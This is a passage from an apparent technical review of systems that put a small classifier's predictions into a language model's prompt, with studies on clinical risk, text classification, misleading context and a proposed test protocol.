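| GPT-5.3 Instant, 0.5 | 83 | 154 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 0.86 | 65 | 84 | 0.874 |

XGBoost missed fewer deaths and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.3 Instant when each model's threshold was chosen to balance these two kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.3 Instant seems much better at identifying patients who will die, but only because it gave most patients high probabilities. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it is a better basis for comparing the models.

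The main example in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) resembles the credit data. About 20% of the patients had ovarian cancer, and the classifiers had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, they caught about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 or rebalancing the training data raised this to 69–75% but lowered the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 96% to 74–78%. Rebalancing also made the classifiers greatly overestimate risk. Lowering the threshold is therefore better when a classifier's probability goes into a prompt, because it doesn't change the probability.

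*An explainable machine learning approach to predicting carbapenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* compares lowering a classifier's threshold with training it on rebalanced data, a comparison missing from the credit study. The ordinary classifier caught 78.2% of resistant infections at a threshold of 0.5 and 84.8% at 0.324. A version trained on rebalanced data caught 87.3% with about the same precision. Lowering the threshold therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement that rebalancing did.

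A lower threshold can't reduce recall, but it can reduce F1. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, chose thresholds using separate validation data for 45 tasks and found that F1 rose by an average of 0.101 for random forests. Where there were fewer than five negative cases for every positive one, as there are in the credit data, F1 fell by an average of 0.009 across all types of model. But that average comes from only four tasks, all easy for most classifiers, about breast tumours and wines. Class weighting had a large effect on the credit data, which suggests that a lower threshold would help there.

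### Predicting whether lung cancer has spread

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 767 patients who had surgery for lung cancer. The cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes in 104 of them. Surgeons want to know about any such spread before operating, because these patients may need other treatment first.

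Four classifiers estimated each patient's risk from 26 features: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates two groups) and a small neural network. Yu and colleagues tested them by cross-validation, so every estimate came from a classifier that hadn't been trained on that patient's data.

The prompt told the language model to act as a thoracic surgeon. It gave the patient's age and other basic details, medical history, blood markers with their normal ranges, and CT scan report, followed by one classifier's estimate. The model first had to estimate the risk from the patient's data alone, then revise this estimate using the classifier's estimate and the overall rate of spread. Because the prompt already contained the classifier's estimate, the model's first estimate wasn't truly independent. Yu and colleagues ran each prompt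 five times and combined the five answers by taking their highest, lowest, median or mean.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone, mean of five answers | 0.749 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with the forest, mean of five answers | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with the forest, median of five answers | 0.782 |
| GPT-5.4 with the forest, median of five answers | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with the forest, median of five answers | 0.757 |
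| Stack of all four classifiers, no language model | 0.767 |

A stack is a model trained to combine several classifiers' predictions. GPT-5.4 nano with the forest beat the stack by about 0.015 AUC and, unlike in the credit study, also beat both the language model alone and the forest alone. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so flagging more patients can't explain the gain.

But 0.782 is the best of 48 results, from three language models, four classifiers and four ways of combining the answers. If we always take the mean of the five answers, the average AUC is 0.769, about 0.02 higher than the classifier's alone. That is almost the same as the stack's AUC, although each of these combinations uses only one classifier.

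Yu and colleagues report a P value for each of the 48 gains in AUC. This is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good, and they count values below 0.05 as significant. GPT-5.4 nano had 12 significant gains out of 16, GPT-5.4 had two and DeepSeek-V3.2 had none. They advise caution because they made many comparisons. A standard correction for 48 comparisons would require a P value below about 0.001, and the lowest was 0.002. The tests also treat the ten rounds of cross-validation as independent, although their training data overlap, so the true P values are probably higher.

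That correction is strict for comparisons as closely related as these, and the AUC rose in 47 of the 48 cases, so the gain is probably real. But it's small and comes from one hospital. Average precision, which gives more weight to the patients at the top of the ranking, improved less reliably. For the random forest, none of the 12 changes was significant, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 average precision fell from 0.402 to between 0.337 and 0.368.

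They don't report a simpler alternative, in which the language model makes its own estimate without seeing the classifier's and ordinary code averages the two. GPT-5.4 nano and the forest were about equally accurate alone, so even an equally weighted average might have been more accurate than either.

A clinician also rated 100 of the language model's explanations for logic, factual accuracy and hallucination, giving 91 of them five out of five and the other nine a four. These ratings suggest the explanations were mostly sound, though one person's ratings may be generous. The clinician didn't rate explanations written without the classifier's estimate, so the ratings can't show whether the estimate reduced hallucination.

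### Adding risk scores to clinical advice

Clinical advice is open-ended text, which gives a language model more room to invent things than a single probability does. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write reports on intensive-care patients. Each report interpreted the patient's risks and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. XGBoost supplied the estimated risk of death. Some prompts also included SHAP values, which show how much each measurement raised or lowered that estimate.

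They generated 1,080 reports for 120 admissions, using three prompts and three sets of inputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the reports out of 100 on a 25-item quality scale called IMPACT.

| Prompt | Patient data only | With risk score | With risk score and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

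The risk score alone added one point or less. The risk score and SHAP values together added 1.2 to 5.3 points, and all three gains were statistically significant. Replacing the simple prompt with the five-turn conversation added about 20 points without any classifier.

Yeh and colleagues don't report how many factual errors the reports contained. IMPACT measures accuracy, but also how comprehensive and well integrated a report is. A report could therefore score higher because it discusses more risk factors, even if it contains as many false statements as before.

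Six clinicians rated only 90 reports from an earlier stage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores agreed very closely with theirs. However, those reports came from the same three prompts, which produce reports of very different quality. Two raters can agree closely on such a set just by recognising which reports came from the better prompts, so this agreement doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reliably detect a difference of one or two points.

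*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did look for factual errors, but in language models that weren't given a risk score. Clinical experts reviewed the models' reasons for predicting death or readmission to hospital. In 17 of 60 false alarms, at least one expert found a factual inconsistency, such as a wrong measurement or a disease the patient didn't have. The experts found none in 39 correct predictions. An accurate risk score might prevent some of these false alarms and the invented evidence that comes with them, but a wrongly high score might lead the model to invent reasons for it. Repeating this review with and without a classifier's score would directly test whether the score affects hallucination.

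### Whether the language model has extra information

The difference between the credit and lymph node results may be due to what information the language model was given. In the credit study, Sonnet 5 was given the same fields as the forest, or fewer. Datta and Prahallad also tried the reverse, adding Sonnet 5's label and confidence to the forest's inputs. This confidence ranked as the forest's most important input, but recall, F1 and AUC each changed by 0.004 or less. Sonnet 5's confidence was a good summary of fields the forest already had, so the odds rule would overstate the value of such a second opinion.

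*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) found a similar result for kidney injury. The study tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, on 300 hospital patients. Given four solved examples, the model was right 68.3% of the time. Adding the five features that most influenced XGBoost's prediction for each patient raised this to 75.3%, but XGBoost alone was right 82.3% of the time.

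Without XGBoost's features, Qwen was right about only nine patients whom XGBoost got wrong, or 3% of the total, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right just 85.3% of the time. When XGBoost's confidence was above 0.85, XGBoost was right 99.0% of the time and Qwen 64.8%, so letting Qwen override those predictions would lower accuracy. When XGBoost's confidence was between 0.70 and 0.85, the two were about equally accurate.

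The language models in the lymph node study had the full medical history and CT report, while the classifiers had only 26 features, some of which came from the same reports. The language models could also use general medical knowledge that a classifier can't learn from 767 patients.

This is a plausible reason for the gain, but the study doesn't isolate it. The gain could also come from GPT-5.4 nano and the forest being about equally accurate, since two models of similar accuracy tend to combine better. Sonnet 5's AUC, by contrast, was 0.07 below its forest's. Repeating the lymph node test with only the 26 features in the prompt would help separate the two explanations. Datta and Prahallad suggest the opposite experiment, giving the language model text that the credit classifiers don't have.

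Extra information doesn't always help a language model. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 tables of hospital measurements, written discharge summaries, or both, and asked whether the patient had died in hospital. Its AUC was 0.813 with the tables, 0.976 with the summaries and 0.920 with both, so adding the tables to the summaries made it worse. The summaries made the task easy because doctors wrote them after the outcome.

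On the same tables, a trained classifier called AdaCare had an AUC of 0.943. This suggests that when a record contains both numbers and text, it is sensible to use the classifier for the tables and give the language model the notes and the classifier's risk score instead of the raw measurements. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. The prompts in the lymph node study included both the classifier's estimate and the blood markers.

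## Testing what the language model adds, and what happens when the classifier is wrong

A language model that receives a classifier's prediction can change the system's accuracy only by overriding that prediction. Some overrides correct a wrong prediction and others spoil a right one, so:

change in accuracy = share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled

The language model can't raise accuracy by more than the share of cases in which it overrides the classifier. If it overrides 2% of cases and is right every time, accuracy rises by two percentage points. If there are two labels and half its overrides are right, accuracy stays the same. With three or more labels, an override can also replace one wrong label with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

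### Checking SuperContext's gains

For each task, Yang and colleagues report how often ChatGPT overrode ELECTRA-large and what share of the overrides were corrections. On QNLI, ChatGPT overrode 15.11% of predictions, and 50.81% of those overrides were corrections. Because QNLI has only two labels, the other 49.19% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The score should therefore rise by 15.11 × (0.5081 − 0.4919), or about 0.24 points, which is close to the published rise of 0.25, from 82.66 to 82.91.

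The table applies the same check to the six tasks that have accuracy scores. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Task | Cases | Overrides | Corrected | Spoiled | Implied gain | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 12,000 | 97 | 69 | 28 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| MNLI | 6,000 | 66 | 28 | at most 38 | −0.17 or higher | −0.06 |
| QNLI | 2,866 | 433 | 220 | 213 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
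| RTE | 4,862 | 191 | 103 | 88 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| MRPC | 6,000 | 84 | 69 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| QQP | 6,000 | 115 | 79 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Most rows fit reasonably well, but MRPC's published gain is less than a third of what the overrides imply. The override counts may come from a different run.

The counts also reveal differences that the scores hide. SST-2 and QNLI have similar gains, but on SST-2 ChatGPT made few overrides and most were right, while on QNLI it changed about one answer in seven and did hardly better than a coin toss. McNemar's test, a standard test for two systems on the same cases, makes this precise. With b corrections and c spoiled answers, it uses

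z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. SST-2 gives 4.2 and QNLI gives 0.3.

Across the six tasks, ChatGPT corrected 568 of ELECTRA-large's roughly 6,400 errors, or 9%. It changed at most 1.3% of the right answers to wrong ones, but this cancelled most of the benefit because there were nearly five times as many right answers as errors.

### Published figures that do not fit together

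Xu and colleagues also published override figures for SuperICL, on three tasks.

| Task | Predictions overridden | Overrides that were right | Implied gain | Headline gain | Gains in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.22% | 81.81% | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.10 to 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 0.23% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| MRPC | 12.50% | 64.71% | 3.68 | 2.94 | 1.22 to 4.90 |

GPT-3.5 can't have gained 0.63 points on MNLI by overriding 0.22% of the predictions, so these two figures must describe different runs or different data. None of the five published runs on any of the three tasks has the gain calculated from the override figures. The MNLI override figures would fit the half of the test with other kinds of text, where the published gain was 0.14. All these numbers come from the 2023 preprint. Xu and colleagues published the paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational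 Linguistics* in August 2024, and the override figures are worth checking against that version before relying on them.

If the MRPC figures are correct, GPT-3.5 corrected 33 of RoBERTa-large's 69 errors and changed 18 of its 339 right answers to wrong ones. That is a far better record than ChatGPT's, and GPT-3.5 mostly overrode low-confidence predictions, as intended. But the net gain of 15 has a z-score of only 2.1, and on SST-2 GPT-3.5 overrode just two predictions.

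The arithmetic also supports the suspicion that ChatGPT copied ELECTRA-large's labels when SuperContext's prompt left out confidence scores. Corrections and new errors could cancel exactly on one task by luck, but they are unlikely to do so on seven. On MNLI, however, the ten-point loss means that ChatGPT must have overridden at least 10% of the predictions, compared with 1.1% when the prompt included confidence. A problem with the output format or scoring on MNLI might explain this odd difference from the other seven tasks.

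Llama 2's gain over ELECTRA-large fails the check. The gain came from a 17-point rise on the MRPC task, but Llama 2 overrode only 2.05% of the predictions there, which could have raised accuracy by about two points at most. This limit applies only if the score is accuracy, but the override table treats it that way by using 100 minus the score as the error rate. The classifier's score of 37.59 is also suspect. ELECTRA-large scored 63.60 on the same two datasets in the ChatGPT experiment, and samples of 2,604 and 6,000 cases shouldn't differ by 26 points. Until someone explains these numbers, the Llama 2 result is not evidence that the method outperforms its classifier.

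### Where a language model's corrections outnumber its mistakes

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, use the same arithmetic to compare language models with a much simpler predictor. For each new case, they took a vote among the eight most similar labelled examples, with closer examples counting for more. They gave four open language models the same eight examples, but not the result of the vote. Across 19 datasets of tables, including medical and credit records, the vote was right 85.50% of the time and the best language model, Gemma 3 27B, 85.26%.

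When only four of the eight examples shared the most common label, three of the four language models beat the vote, by up to 3.6 points. When five to seven examples agreed, every model changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. On a diabetes dataset, Gemma 3 12B corrected the answer in 11.17% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 21.56%, so its accuracy was 63.90%, against 74.29% for the vote.

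The language models also did worse than the vote when the examples were divided and unusually different from the new case. It therefore made sense to consult a language model on a divided vote only if the examples were still fairly relevant.

A developer can group the language model's overrides by the classifier's confidence in the same way. If most overrides of predictions above 0.9 change right answers to wrong ones, ordinary code can ignore those overrides and keep the rest.

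### A better classifier as a baseline

A better classifier might improve results more than adding a language model does, as DeBERTa-v3-large did on MRPC, so a gain over one classifier doesn't show that the language model is necessary. Xu and colleagues' full comparison also covers MNLI and SST-2.

| System | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |
| SuperICL with RoBERTa-large | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
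| DeBERTa-v3-large alone | 90.49 | 96.56 | 90.44 |
| SuperICL with DeBERTa-v3-large | 90.76 | 96.79 | 90.93 |

DeBERTa-v3-large alone beat SuperICL with RoBERTa-large by 1.2 points on MNLI and 4.4 points on MRPC. On SST-2, it classified two fewer of the 872 sentences correctly.

Adding GPT-3.5 to DeBERTa-v3-large on MRPC classified only two more sentence pairs correctly out of 408. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gain shrank because the two models were closer in ability, and they expect a more advanced language model to restore it. Beno's later experiment gives little support for that expectation, since GPT-4o gained less from ELECTRA-large's predictions than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did.

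### A classifier that is usually wrong

Xu and colleagues tested SuperICL with a bad classifier by using ANLI, an inference test written in three rounds by people trying to fool a model. RoBERTa was a target in the second and third rounds. Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, drew the demonstrations from MNLI as well, and tested the system on 3,200 ANLI cases.

| ANLI cases | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5 with demonstrations | SuperICL |
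|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| Round 2 | 27.4 | 52.4 | 42.7 |
| Round 3 | 24.6 | 52.6 | 44.2 |
| All | 30.8 | 54.7 | 47.4 |

With three labels, guessing would score about 33%, so RoBERTa-large did worse than guessing in the last two rounds. SuperICL got 533 more cases right than RoBERTa-large, a gain of 17 points, which means that GPT-3.5 overrode at least one prediction in six. But SuperICL got 232 fewer right than GPT-3.5 did without the classifier. Adding the classifier therefore lowered accuracy by seven points, which comparing SuperICL only with RoBERTa-large would not have shown.

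The demonstrations probably made this worse. They came from RoBERTa-large's own training data, where it is nearly always right, so the prompt made its predictions look reliable, but it was wrong on seven in ten ANLI cases. In Mojarradi and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, the classifier was just as bad, but the demonstrations were the same kind of question as the test, and Llama 3 still learned to use the classifier's predictions. When the data change, a few dozen newly labelled demonstrations may therefore help more than a longer prompt.

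ANLI is an extreme case, but ordinary data can cause a similar loss. On SuperContext's Quora questions, ChatGPT alone beat the classifier by 15 points, but the combination beat it by less than one. On ANLI, SuperICL kept about 70% of GPT-3.5's lead over the classifier.

### What studies of misleading text add

Recent studies have tested newer models with wrong information in their prompts, either a passage, a search result or a set of worked examples. None used a classifier's label and confidence. Their percentages don't apply directly to classifier predictions, since a language model may give less weight to a small classifier's guess than to a passage presented as evidence. The studies do suggest when a language model is likely to follow a wrong prediction.

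*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly without help. After reading one false statement that supported a wrong option, the models switched to that option 75.4% of the time. They switched 29.3% of the time after reading a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015.

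Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered web search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, 14 models gave that wrong answer 56.4% of the time on average, ranging from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so 33% to 40% of the time.

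Across all questions, the 14 models adopted plausible wrong answers 68.0% of the time and unrelated ones, such as "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor, 12.6% of the time. A classifier's wrong label is always one of the task's possible labels, so it is closer to a plausible wrong answer than to an unrelated one.

Whether a language model follows wrong information also depends on how well it recalls the fact unaided. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) altered numbers and dates in passages by increasing amounts. For facts the model reliably recalled, it soon began to reject the altered passage. For facts it seldom or never recalled, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time, even when the change was extreme. This is a problem for SuperICL and SuperContext, because developers are most likely to add a classifier on tasks where the language model is weak.

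The order of the information can also change the result. When the MisleadQA models received both a correct and a false statement, they chose the false answer 38.1% of the time if the false statement came first and 3.9% if the correct one did. For some tasks, it also matters whether a tool or the user supplies the information. In the study of unreliable tools, six models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculations returned by a code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. For search results, this made little difference. A developer who lets the language model call the classifier as a tool should therefore test that version separately.

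#### Confidence, instructions and training

The closest evidence on confidence scores comes from the same study. Yang, Song and colleagues attached a reliability label to each altered search result and told six models to take it into account.

| Reliability label | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| "Low" | 70.3% |
| "High" | 74.9% |

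Lowering the stated reliability from 0.95 to 0.10 reduced adoption by only 2.2 points, and the words "Low" and "High" worked slightly better than numbers. The prompts had no solved examples showing how often results with each label were right. SuperICL's demonstrations show this for the classifier's confidence, so they may make the numbers more useful.

Instructions helped somewhat. Telling the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations. Accuracy barely fell when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare results with their stored knowledge reduced adoption to 67.6% for search, but it also lowered accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

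A stricter instruction can reduce wrong answers by making models abstain, but it can also remove most of the correct ones. Wang, Chu and colleagues told the MisleadQA models to use only statements that applied to the question and to abstain if there were none. When the models were given a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, wrong choices fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The models were following the instruction, but reporting only the drop in wrong choices would make the change look much more successful than it was.

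Reasoning aloud is not a reliable safeguard either. When two Qwen models gave the code tool's wrong result as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%.

Demonstrations can mislead more than statements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models a false rule with worked examples, such as a formula for force that uses an object's final speed instead of its change in speed. They then asked for the real answer to a new problem. Among responses that matched either the real answer or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 55.1% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. For the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised this rate by 30 points on average, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5. Similarly, a SuperICL prompt in which the classifier is nearly always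 right could teach the language model to copy the classifier's answers, even on new data where the classifier is unreliable.

Training can make things worse. Li and colleagues found that MetaICL, a common way of training models to learn from demonstrations, lowered the same rate for all four models they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 20.5% to 4.3%. Their own method, which mixes cases where the demonstrated rule applies with cases where it doesn't, raised Llama's rate to 43.3% and Qwen3-14B's from 24.1% to 36.9%, but made no real difference for Qwen3-4B.

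Fine-tuning a language model with helpful text in its prompts can also make it depend on that text. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions accompanied by eight documents and varied how many were from the right subject. Models trained with more documents from the right subject did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when they supported a wrong answer or were missing. A language model fine-tuned with a classifier's predictions in its prompts could come to depend on them too. That may be why Beno's GPT-4o-mini did about five points worse when its fine-tuning included ELECTRA-base's predictions.

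A developer can also get the language model's answer before showing it the doubtful information. Zhou and colleagues did this with passages of text, then had two copies of the model debate whether the passage was reliable, with a third as judge. If the judge rejected the passage, the system used the model's original answer when its confidence was at least 0.90 and otherwise abstained. On altered passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 49.9% and GPT-4o's from 42.3% to 54.5%. On correct passages, both models' accuracy fell by four to five points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse overall than with ordinary prompting. With a classifier there is no passage to debate, so a developer could compare the classifier's answer with the language model's in code.

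### A test protocol

A developer needs labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier or as demonstrations. One set should come from the source the system will serve, and another from a different source. Both sets have to be large because overrides are rare. If a language model overrides 3% of predictions on a two-label task and 58% of those overrides are corrections, as in SuperContext, it takes about 5,300 cases for the expected gain to reach two standard errors. A test with 500 cases would contain about 15 overrides.

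The developer should choose the prompt and other settings on separate data, then make these runs on both test sets.

| Run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | What score does the pair have to beat? |
| A stronger classifier alone | Would a better small model do the same job? |
| Language model alone, with the same demonstrations | Does the classifier help or hurt? |
| The pair | How many predictions does the language model correct, and how many does it spoil? |
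| The pair with shuffled labels | How much does the language model copy? |
| The pair with shuffled confidences | Does it use the confidence for each case? |
| The two models' separate answers, combined in code | Does putting the prediction in the prompt have any advantage? |

If the language model can abstain, it should get the same instruction about when to abstain whether it runs alone or with the classifier. The runs are also worth repeating with several draws of demonstrations.

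#### Shuffled and deliberately wrong predictions

In the shuffled-label run, the developer randomly moves each prediction, with its confidence, to another case and leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and the language model alone is right 80% of the time. If the language model always copies the shuffled predictions, it will score about 50%. If it ignores them, it will still score 80%. A score of 62% would suggest that it copied about 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62.

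In the shuffled-confidence run, the developer leaves the labels in place and swaps confidences only between cases with the same predicted label. If accuracy doesn't fall, the language model isn't making good use of each case's confidence. Shuffling is a cleaner test than deleting the confidences, which the SuperICL and SuperContext experiments did, because deletion also changes the wording of the prompt.

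A further run can measure how often a wrong label from the classifier changes the language model's answer. The developer takes cases that the language model answers correctly on its own and adds a wrong label with a stated confidence of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. If the model uses the confidence sensibly, it will change its correct answer much less often at 0.55 than at 0.95. If it changes its answer equally often at all three levels, calibrating the classifier more carefully won't help.

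#### Invented answers, missed answers and cost

For questions about a passage, the developer should record these outcomes separately for every run, along with the score for always abstaining.

| Outcome | Unanswerable question | Answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | Correct | Missed answer |
| Gave an answer | Invented answer | Correct or wrong answer |
| Broke the output format | Count separately | Count separately |

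The equivalent for classification is to count labels outside the allowed list separately from wrong labels within it. If the system also gives reasons, people should check a sample of them against the source text without knowing whether the prompt included the classifier's prediction. The sample should include cases where the language model overrode the classifier, because the explanation is most likely to matter there.

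The extra delay and cost of using both models depend on which one the developer would otherwise use alone. The language model can't start until the classifier finishes, so the total delay is the sum of the two, as Xu and colleagues point out. In the intent-detection tests by Arora and colleagues, the classifier took 0.03 seconds and Claude 3 Haiku took 2.35. At those speeds, using both takes about 1% longer than using the language model alone, but nearly 80 times as long as using the classifier alone.

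The cost of each extra correct answer is a useful way to compare systems. The override counts for SuperContext's six accuracy tasks show a net gain of about 150 correct answers from 37,728 calls to ChatGPT, or roughly 250 calls for each extra correct answer. If a call costs a tenth of a cent, that is 25 cents per extra correct answer. Sending only low-confidence cases to the language model should reduce this cost if they include most of the useful overrides.
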